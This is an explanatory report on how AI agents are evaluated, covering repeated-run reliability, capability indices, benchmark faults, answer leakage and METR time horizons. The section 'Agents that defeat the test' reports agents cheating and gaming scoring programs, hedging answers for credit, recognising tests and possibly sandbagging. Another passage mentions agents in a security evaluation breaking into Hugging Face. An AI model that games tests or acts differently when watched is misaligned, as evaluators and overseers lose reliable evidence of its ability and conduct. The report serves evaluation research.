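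Doing 3,000 runs can be affordable. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compared nine models on nine benchmarks, did more than 21,000 runs for about $40,000, or just under $2 a run. At that rate, 3,000 runs would cost less than $6,000. Collecting 3,000 varied invoices and working out the right answer for each would probably cost much more.

### Whether reliability has kept pace with accuracy

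*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reports the most detailed comparison so far. Researchers at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that earlier researchers had checked for errors. Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random 20 per cent of the time, and changed details such as date formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

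The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness to such changes, and predictability, which is how well the agent's confidence matches its success. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA.

Agents often failed when repeating a task they had already solved, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many made mistakes when a request was reworded. A supplier who writes "please settle the attached" instead of "please pay this invoice" could therefore cause more trouble than a brief database failure.

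The findings on confidence matter most for unattended work, because an agent must recognise difficult cases to pass them to a person. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that their reported confidence is closer to their actual success rate. But an agent could be perfectly calibrated by reporting 90 per cent confidence on every invoice and getting 90 per cent of them right, and this would not help anyone choose which invoices to check. That requires discrimination, which means higher confidence on successes than on failures. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks, but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

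The researchers kept safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster. The newest models broke rules much less often, and severe violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation for every model. However, a language model judged these violations, and the researchers acknowledge that such judgements have reliability problems.

It is unclear how far the overall result generalises, because the study used two benchmarks with one scaffold for each, and another scaffold might produce a different profile. Most models were already close to the maximum on two of the robustness measures, so those scores had little room to rise. Five attempts at each of 26 tasks make 130 runs, which is enough to reveal large inconsistencies but far too few to show that an agent makes errors in fewer than one in 1,000 payments.

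Greater capability would make separate reliability measures redundant only if an agent succeeded on every run. Until then, an agent can raise its average success rate while becoming less consistent, by passing about half the time on tasks it used to always fail. A company that wants to remove the clerk should therefore ask for repeated-run results as well as accuracy.

### Order and distance on a scale

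Suppose agents A, B and C pay 60, 80 and 90 per cent of invoices correctly. The success rate rises by 20 percentage points from A to B and by 10 from B to C, so the second step looks half as large. The error rate halves each time, from 40 to 20 to 10 per cent, so by that measure the two steps look equal. Both measures rank the agents in the same order.

Measurement theorists classify scales by how much information remains when the numbers are transformed, and *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies this classification to AI. An ordinal scale gives only an order. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences represent equal amounts, but the zero point is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as money, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense.

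The percentage of invoices paid correctly is a ratio scale, because 80 per cent is twice 40, but treating it as a measure of capability is a problem. *Position* (2025), which argues that evaluators should state their theory of capability, points out that an average score implicitly treats every question as equally informative. If a test designer adds 50 easy invoices, the gaps between agents' scores change even though the agents are the same.

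The research group Epoch AI tries to overcome this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the underlying method, which gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, then finds the values that best fit the known scores. In the version behind the index, the expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))), an S-shaped curve. With a steepness of 1, a model that scores 27 per cent is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, and a model that scores 88 per cent is two units above it. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It describes the index as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

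*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, August 2026) argues that claims such as "progress is accelerating" or "this was a big leap" need an interval scale, and that none exists for AI capability. Using a test score to judge what people care about takes two inferences, one from the score to what the test measures and another from that to what people care about. The order of scores can carry over if both links are reasonably good. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who scores 4, but nobody would conclude that they are 50 per cent better. For the distances between scores to carry over, each link would have to be almost as exact as a law of physics.

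Lewis then argues that the distances in Epoch AI's index come from the assumed curve. The calculation assumes that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, apart from shifts and stretches. There is little reason to expect chess puzzles and coding tasks to share one, and without that assumption the data determine only the order. Benchmark designers also aim their tests at current models, so the tests change as the models do. Lewis estimates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. This might explain part of the acceleration that the index shows in 2024, though Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. Lewis also sees no reason to assume that doubling an agent's time horizon, which rates agents by how long their tasks take people, doubles its capability.

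Several replies to Lewis have some merit. One commenter notes that even temperature scales rest partly on convention, and that engineers manage by building models that predict a concrete outcome and repeatedly checking where those models fail. Another says that almost everyone who works on these metrics already agrees with Lewis. Epoch AI concedes that other things people care about need not be linear in the units of its index. But it also holds that changes in the index's slope indicate faster or slower progress, and its *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses the index that way. Lewis rejects that inference, so the agreement is incomplete.

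A more technical reply is that the fit was practically identical when the index's creators replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line that levels off at 0 and 100 per cent. The broad trend therefore doesn't depend on the exact curve, as Lewis accepts, but we also can't tell from the data which curve is right. And since both versions give all benchmarks a common shape, the comparison doesn't address Lewis's main objection. A better test would be to recalculate the index using only benchmarks older than the model being scored, and see whether the acceleration remains.

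Others have looked for more natural units. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier post that makes a similar case against benchmark scores, raises fewer objections to quantities such as an agent's profits or the time it saves people. One of its readers suggests chess-style Elo ratings, which treat each benchmark as a contest between models. Lewis replies that Elo gives a real scale, but only for the odds of beating other models.

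The evidence for rankings is much better. *Messier* (2026) ranked 74 models using separate data on agents and a simpler statistical model, and its ranking had a rank correlation of 0.84 with Epoch AI's index. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* estimated agents' results on eight benchmarks from a subset of the tasks, and predicted rankings more accurately than scores. On one benchmark of web tasks, the predicted scores were less accurate than guessing the average, but the rank correlation stayed above 0.9. Patel's warning still applies, because a ranking that holds across benchmarks may not hold in a particular finance office.

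Lewis seems right about the index. If squaring all the scores would change a claim, the scores alone cannot support it. Squaring 4, 5 and 6 gives 16, 25 and 36, which keeps the order but turns steady progress into accelerating progress. A regulator can therefore use an index to decide which models to examine first, but should not treat a 10-point rise as a fixed amount of extra risk. For accounts payable, the company can use a better unit by counting misdirected payments and adding up the money.

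### Reporting cost with success

A success rate means little unless its cost is also reported, because agents can often succeed more by making more attempts. An agent that succeeds half the time will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts 99.9 per cent of the time. If a program can pick out the correct answer, that agent might outrank a better one that had only one attempt. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a success is c/p, or (c + v)/p when each attempt also needs a check costing v.

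For unattended payments, the cost of an agent should also include the errors that nobody catches. The expected cost per invoice is c + (1 − p)L, where c is the agent's price per invoice, p is its success rate and L is the average loss from an error. Suppose one agent costs $0.20 an invoice and is right 90 per cent of the time, and another costs $2.00 and is right 95 per cent of the time. If the average loss is $10, the expected cost is $1.20 an invoice for the cheaper agent and $2.50 for the more expensive one. If the average loss is $100, the expected costs are $10.20 and $7.00. The cheaper agent has the lower expected cost only when the average loss is below $36, a threshold that cannot be calculated from the success rates or the prices alone.

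According to *Beyond the Leaderboard*, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's researchers proposed cost-adjusted comparisons for this reason. They also found that having models reason longer lowered accuracy in most of the runs they studied, so spending more does not guarantee a better result.

Average cost can be misleading. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found that the amount of computing used on the same task varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA, and became less predictable on harder tasks for most models. A company needs to know how much the most expensive invoices cost to process, as well as the typical one.

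The right spending limit depends on what the test is meant to find out. A company choosing an agent should test it with the budget it will have in use. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent could carry out a cyberattack should avoid a tight budget. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* notes that such a budget can stop the agent before it has shown what it can do. A low score would then reflect the evaluator's budget, and a determined attacker might spend more.

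## Benchmarks with automatic scoring

An agent benchmark consists of tasks, an environment where the agent carries them out, and a program that scores the results. Nobody has to watch the agent or judge its work, so a developer can test a new agent within days of building it. Benchmark scores are therefore often the first evidence a regulator sees about a new agent.

### One task from start to finish

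*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 1,490 tasks from 55 fields of computer-based work. More than 250 practitioners supplied projects they had already completed, many of which had taken them days or weeks.

One task comes from manufacturing. Before a factory makes a mould for a plastic part, engineers simulate how the molten plastic will fill it, to find out how much pressure the machine must apply and how long each part will take. The agent must open a project in Moldex3D, a simulation program, and enter the settings from a file. It must then run analyses of filling, packing, cooling and warping, and write the resulting pressures, forces, times, volumes and weights into a results file.

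A set-up script puts a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated on a remote server, into the same starting state for every agent. The machine has separate folders for the input files, the software, the agent's output and the correct answers, which the agent cannot access. The agent can run commands, edit files, and use 14 tools for operating the desktop, such as clicking, typing and taking screenshots. If it doesn't finish within five hours, as happened in 3.8 per cent of runs, the scoring program marks whatever is in the output folder.

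Claude Opus 4.7, running in Anthropic's scaffold Claude Code, set up the simulation properly but estimated some of the figures instead of taking them from the finished calculation. The scoring program first checked that the results file existed, was readable and contained values. A run that fails any of these checks scores zero. The program then compared each figure with the hidden answer, allowing a 1 per cent difference, and gave the run 0.476 out of 1.

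Whoever writes the scoring program decides how much credit partial success earns. One task asks for instructions for a milling machine, and any collision in the simulated cut scores zero. Otherwise the score is 0.7a + 0.3b, where a is the share of the part's surface within 0.3 mm of the reference shape and b is the share within 2 mm. A part with 80 per cent of its surface within 0.3 mm and all of it within 2 mm scores 0.86. About 93 per cent of the published task types use only ordinary code for scoring. The rest, such as rendered scenes, also use a model that answers narrow questions about the result.

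The leaderboard reports an average score and the share of tasks with full marks. The mould run's score of 0.476 counted towards the average but not towards the share with full marks. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 53.6 out of 100 and got full marks on 30.6 per cent of 152 tasks, according to *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the newsletter of Berkeley RDI, which co-leads the benchmark. By late November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with an average of 77.4 and full marks on 45.9 per cent of tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*.

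Some of that rise probably comes from a change of tasks, because version 1.1 has only 122. In the same scaffold and at the same effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 38.2 per cent of the 147 tasks on an archived leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, and 43.4 per cent of the 122. Comparing the two leaders on the newer set is fairer. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 37 of those tasks and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 56.

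The gaps between the top agents are much smaller. The second- and third-place agents each passed 53 tasks, and the fifth-place agent passed 51. A pass rate of 45 per cent on 122 tasks has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, or five to six tasks, so a different sample of similar tasks could easily reorder these agents.

### Faulty tasks and faulty scoring

A faulty scoring program can fail a good agent or pass a useless one. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to help designers catch such faults. The first part covers task validity, which means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. The second covers outcome validity, which means that the scoring program reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. The third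 covers how designers report their results. Many items are practical, such as whether the set-up clears away files from the previous task, or whether an agent could pass by listing every possible answer.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting.

One of the ten was τ-bench, the customer-service test with the refund agent. Its airline tasks include requests that the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, where the right outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that returned only empty responses therefore passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks, more than the GPT-4o agent's 35 per cent. On SWE-Lancer, which uses freelance programming jobs, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100 per cent without completing any of the jobs. They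 put the worst errors at 100 per cent in relative terms, meaning that the whole score could be false, as on SWE-Lancer.

These two cases show what could go wrong, but KernelBench is better evidence that faults distort the scores of real agents, since nobody sells an agent that returns empty messages. KernelBench asks agents to write code for graphics chips. Its tests were too weak, so they overstated how often agents wrote correct code by 31 percentage points.

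Faults can also make agents look worse than they are. Each task in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, gives an agent a real bug report and the program's code, then checks its fix with tests the agent has not seen. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping the best 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers re-examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. In one task, the tests require a function named `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the bug report, so many correct fixes fail.

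That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so faulty tasks could explain most of the remaining failures. Three people had carefully reviewed each task without catching these faults, which suggests that a benchmark needs a second audit once agents begin to do well on it.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that benchmark as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Agents must have been passing some of the broken tasks, because otherwise no score could go much above 70 per cent. They may have passed some of these because the tests accept incomplete fixes. The number of broken tasks is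 also uncertain, because a review assisted by AI agents found 200 and human reviewers found 249.

### Leaked answers and withheld tests

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests require a setting called `edit_only` that the instructions don't clearly specify, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning correctly identified the software version that introduced it. The benchmark's tasks come from public code that developers also use to train models, so GPT-5.2 may have seen them in training.

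The auditors then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every task. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. In one case Gemini did so from the task ID alone. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, but did not estimate how many points this added.

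The obvious remedy for leakage is to withhold tasks. Sun and colleagues published only 150 of their 1,490, and the organisers plan to replace the public set about every six months. To check that the public tasks were representative, they ran one agent on the full collection, and its pass rates by field correlated at 0.89 with those on the public tasks. If later agents improve much faster on the public tasks than on the private ones, leakage will be a likely reason.

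On 27 July 2026, NIST announced a similar programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, which tests models on data their developers have not seen. Bennet (2026), in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*, reports that participation is voluntary for both data and model suppliers. The first of the programme's four phases has three tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and will admit very few outside models. All three tasks involve analysing images, so the programme does not yet provide evidence about agents.

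Keeping a test secret also makes its faults harder to find. Outsiders found the faults in τ-bench because they could read its tasks and run its scoring program. A secret test with the same faults might mislead people for years. NIST could reduce this risk by letting a few independent auditors inspect its data under a confidentiality agreement, and by publishing each set of tasks after retiring it.

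### Scaffolds, time limits and refusals

Sun and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. When they changed the model but kept the OpenClaw scaffold, the pass rate ranged from 4.3 to 21.1 per cent. With GPT-5.5 in five scaffolds, it ranged only from 19.1 to 24.0 per cent, and with Claude Opus 4.7 in three, from 13.2 to 20.4 per cent. They conclude that the choice of model matters about three times as much as the choice of scaffold.

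This comparison probably understates the scaffold's effect, because it compares a dozen models, several of them weak, with a few good scaffolds. It also excludes the results for GPT-5.4, which show a much wider gap between scaffolds. That model passed 20.5 per cent of tasks in OpenClaw and 7.2 per cent in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Even a seven-point difference would have moved November's leading agent from first place to seventh.

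Time limits can also affect scores. In September 2025, Terminal-Bench (2025), a benchmark of command-line tasks, asked the makers of an agent called OB-1 to resubmit their scores with the correct time limits. OB-1 came first again, but nobody could have known from its original score that it would.

A model's score can depend heavily on how testers handle refusals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 declines some questions on sensitive subjects, and the testing company Vals AI let a second Anthropic model answer those. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the pair scored 93 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and came second. With refusals counted as failures, Fable 5 scored 56 per cent and came 94th. A laboratory that wants to buy the product may need the lower figure, but a regulator would learn little from it about what the model could do without its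 safeguards.

### Agents that defeat the test

If the estimates in the mould task had all fallen within 1 per cent of the hidden answers, the agent could have earned full marks for figures it had partly guessed. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) looked for such passes in five agents' results on Agents' Last Exam. They ran the benchmark's scoring program again on the saved output, traced where each answer came from, compared the agent's closing message with what had happened, and repeated each task five times. Only 19 of the 84 recorded passes satisfied all four checks. On Terminal-Bench, with a partly different set of agents, 76 of 180 did.

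Not all of the remaining passes were cheats, and on Terminal-Bench the most common reason for rejecting a pass was that the result changed between runs. The stability check is also unreliable, since it rated 25 per cent of 87 tasks unstable for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one round, then 46 per cent of a 50-task sample of the same tasks in a second.

The check on where answers came from is more relevant to cheating. It found no visible work behind the answers in 1 of Claude Opus 5's 22 passes and 10 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21. Sediqin and colleagues do not claim that the agents meant to deceive. None of GPT-5.6 Sol's 19 passes on Terminal-Bench failed this check, so the behaviour also depends on the test.

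METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, had this problem in June 2026, when it could not make a robust estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability because the model cheated. Results from Agents' Last Exam help to explain why. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 21 of the 97 tasks that Sediqin and colleagues assessed, but 10 of those passes were doubtful. Its pass rate is 22 per cent if the doubtful passes count as successes and 11 per cent if they count as failures. Its pass rate without cheating could be anywhere between the two, because an agent that took a shortcut might also have been able to complete the task without it. The more an agent cheats, the wider this range becomes.

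Designers can close loopholes as they find them. Mercor (2026), which runs APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional work, discovered in July that models were raising their scores by hedging their answers. It changed the benchmark so that noncommittal answers no longer earn credit. Claude Fable 5.1 stayed in first place, but the ranking of other agents changed.

Some models also recognise tests. While working on the task with the `edit_only` setting, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that "Hidden tests will check new behavior." In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript higher about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 92 per cent for people.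 Models did better with transcripts of agents at work than with chats.

Normally a pass is good evidence that an agent can do a task, and repeated failure is weaker evidence that it cannot. Cheating makes a pass less convincing, because the agent may not have used the ability being tested. If an agent can recognise the test, its failures and its good behaviour are also less convincing, because it may be sandbagging or concealing, a risk that Casper and Mindermann raise. In these cases, a raw score measures only how often the scoring program accepted the agent's output under test conditions. To learn more, someone has to read a sample of the runs.

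### Security tests depend on the attacker's effort

Some security benchmarks measure how well an agent attacks other systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 100 per cent on one of these, ExploitBench. A perfect score shows that the model can do everything in the test, but not how much more it can do. Running such tests can also cause harm, as when agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

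Other benchmarks measure how safely an agent behaves when a request or its surroundings could lead it to do harm. Koch and Wellbrock cite Agent-SafetyBench, which tested 16 agents on 2,000 cases. None scored above 60 per cent for safety. A fixed list of cases is useful for comparing agents, but real attackers can study an agent and try something not on the list.

They can also keep trying. Even if each independent attempt has only a 1 per cent chance of success, 500 attempts have a 99 per cent chance of at least one success. Koch and Wellbrock also cite ToolSafe, a safeguard that checks each step. It reduced harmful tool calls by 65 per cent on average. A similar reduction would cut the chance per attempt to 0.35 per cent, but 500 attempts would still have an 83 per cent chance of at least one success.

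Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who learns from failures will do better than a calculation assuming independence predicts, and an attacker will do worse if the company blocks their account after ten tries. A resistance score therefore means little without a description of the attack, including how many attempts the testers made, how long they had, how skilled they were and what they knew about the agent. For example, "two specialists failed to extract a payment in 80 hours" is more useful to a bank than "94 per cent secure".

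### Tests of many agents together

Benchmarks for groups of agents are less developed. Koch and Wellbrock describe one, MultiAgentBench, which scores agents on the milestones they reach and on how well they collaborate and compete.

A team of agents inside one product is fairly easy to test. According to Berkeley RDI, one setting of GPT-5.6 coordinates four agents working in parallel. A benchmark can treat them as a single agent and score their joint result. Testing is much harder when the agents belong to different companies. If a customer's shopping agent persuades a shop's refund agent to pay a claim that the shop's policy forbids, one agent has succeeded and the other has failed. The benchmark's designer has to decide whose success counts, or measure something else, such as how often the group breaks the shop's rules.

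The number of combinations is a further obstacle. Fifteen agents can form 105 pairs and 455 groups of three. Running Claude Opus 5.5 through the 147 tasks on the archived leaderboard cost an estimated $1,340. If a multi-agent test cost $1,000 per group, testing every pair would cost $105,000 and every group of three another $455,000, and evaluators would have to start again when a developer released a new model. They will have to choose a few combinations, ideally the ones that are most common or could do the most damage.

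### What a regulator can learn from a score

A benchmark is good for comparing agents that did the same tasks with the same time limit and similar scaffolds, and this comparison helps a regulator decide which agents to examine first. A benchmark can also show that an ability exists. If an agent completes a dangerous task once and a reviewer confirms from the record that the work was real, the regulator knows that the agent can do it.

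Benchmark scores cannot establish that a low-scoring agent is harmless or that a high-scoring one is ready for a particular workplace. Sun and colleagues argue, however, that agents able to pass nearly all of their benchmark would be ready for sustained professional work. Their tasks are closer to real jobs than most, but each comes with a complete description that experts have checked, whereas ordinary requests are often incomplete or wrong.

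*XYEval* (2026) added misleading suggestions to existing benchmarks to test how agents respond when the person asking gives bad advice. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 89 to 79 and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 86 to 54. Their original scores, less than four points apart, gave little indication of how differently the two agents would handle a confused customer. The other customer service and coding scores also fell, except Gemini 3.7 Flash's on SWE-Bench Pro, which rose slightly.

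General benchmarks rarely address governments' needs. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) reviewed papers introducing new agent benchmarks and concluded that the benchmarks don't meet those needs. A regulator can still ask a developer who submits a headline score to supply the task version, scaffold, time limit, treatment of refusals and results of repeated runs, along with full records of some successful attempts for an outsider to read. For a decision about refund agents at banks, the regulator could commission a few hundred withheld tasks based on real complaints, including some customers who misremember what they bought and some who are lying.

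## Tasks timed against human experts

METR, the nonprofit that could not get a robust estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, measures how large a task an agent can handle by how long the task takes a human expert. A benchmark score of 45 per cent gives little idea of this. METR times experts on a set of tasks, then estimates the task length at which an agent will succeed half the time. This length is the agent's 50 per cent time horizon. Researchers, journalists and investors often cite METR's graph of rising horizons. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

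### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has complete instructions, and a program can score the result. A long task has to be one connected piece of work, such as debugging a complex system in which every fix exposes another fault. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time.

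METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience to do the tasks, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents and work as fast as they can. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's work, reports that in the original study they earned extra for speed or success, and failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or reached eight hours. METR rates each task by the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in two, four and eight hours, the rating is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, or four hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

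To test an agent, METR connects the model to a scaffold and adjusts the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger set, for a total of about 1,000 runs. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and METR rescores them where necessary. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time:

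P = 1/(1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human expert, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, lengthening a task from one hour to two has the same effect on the odds of success as lengthening it from eight hours to 16.

For example, an agent with h = 16 hours and b = 0.6 has a predicted success rate of 92 per cent on one-hour tasks, 50 per cent on 16-hour tasks and 35 per cent on 32-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon is the task length t at which P = 0.8, which requires b(log₂ h − log₂ t) to equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the horizon is 2.31 doublings below 16 hours, or about 3.2 hours.

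The slope matters as much as the horizon to someone who needs dependable work. With b = 1, an agent with the same 16-hour horizon would have an 80 per cent horizon of 6.1 hours. At 99 per cent reliability, the first agent's horizon would be less than five minutes. METR doesn't report 99 per cent horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

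### What the number does not mean

A 16-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, measured by the time it takes human experts, not how long an agent can work. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The week-long runs that Tabassi and colleagues want evaluators to study therefore need their own tests.

The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours on METR's first suite. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

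The human times come from people who are new to the task. A repair that takes a skilled contractor two hours might take the programmer who wrote the software 20 minutes. METR therefore compares a horizon to what a new hire or freelancer could do, and says that an agent with an eight-hour horizon could not replace a professional for a day. It also expects horizons to differ enormously between fields, and in follow-up work it found similar exponential growth outside software, though the horizons differed in length.

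METR rejects the idea that the graph shows AI will soon replace a large part of the office workforce, though Transformer points out that many people who share the graph imply this. Most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score, and METR's studies found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

### A record that outgrew its tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the metric with 170 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, compared with two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019. That is a 1,500-fold rise in six years, or a doubling about every seven months.

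In January 2026 METR released a larger suite, *Time Horizon 1.1*, with 228 tasks. METR rated 31 of them at eight hours or more, up from 14. The additional long tasks narrowed the uncertainty about the best models but did not remove it.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (earliest version tested) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
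| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 hours or more | no reliable upper limit |

The first five rows show METR's January estimates, from before it corrected a fitting mistake in March. The intervals widen sharply towards the bottom of the table. For Claude Opus 4.6, the upper end is 12 times the lower end. The range covers about 3.6 doublings, or 16 months of progress at the rate METR had measured for models released since 2023.

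The main cause is a shortage of long tasks. METR had human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. When it tested Claude Mythos Preview, it had only five tasks rated at 16 hours or more. If an agent had an independent 50 per cent chance of passing each of those five, it would pass at least four or at most one of them 37.5 per cent of the time, giving a measured success rate of at least 80 or at most 20 per cent. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

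A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them or bounds their ability. On an ordinary benchmark, their scores cluster near 100 per cent. A time horizon can keep rising past the length of the longest task because it is read from a fitted curve, but estimates beyond that length depend on the curve's assumed shape. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) warned in April that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

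The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR re-estimated 14 models in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. Because estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose, the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. The two calculations used slightly different sets of models, but most of the apparent speed-up came from new tasks and new runs. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

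### The November 2026 update

METR next tried to raise the upper limit of its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

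Estimating how long a task takes is far cheaper than paying people to do it, but errors in the estimates carry over to the agent's time horizon. If experts guess 60 hours for tasks that really take 30, an agent that can do half of those tasks gets a horizon twice as long as it should. Researchers could check for this by having the same experts estimate shorter tasks that others have already timed, although experts who are accurate on eight-hour tasks may not be accurate on 80-hour ones.

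*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing an article in The Information, that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that time horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months. Forty hours is 48 times the 50 minutes that Kwa and colleagues measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That increase is 5.6 doublings, which would take 20 months at the new rate, the same as the time between the two METR publications.

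The doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies between January's two estimates of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. It therefore does not show that progress has recently sped up or slowed down. A doubling time should be reported with its start date and task suite, because changing either can move it by weeks.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2026 that by the end of the year agents would probably no longer fail half of all 24-hour tasks. Agents had already built imperfect web browsers and compilers, which would take a person weeks or months. Cotra doubted that METR could create enough similar tasks by then to measure the true horizon. METR's later estimate of a working week bears out the first prediction. The second is harder to judge because METR did produce an estimate, but the lengths of the tasks it used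 are themselves partly estimates.

METR's standard analysis treats each task's human time as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounts for failed attempts, small numbers of testers and guessed times. The intervals around the horizons widened by 14 per cent. Including the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, because the average successful time leaves out everyone who gave up. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

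The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged. But if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest testers, their times would make those tasks in particular look too short, and METR would be underestimating how fast horizons grow. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

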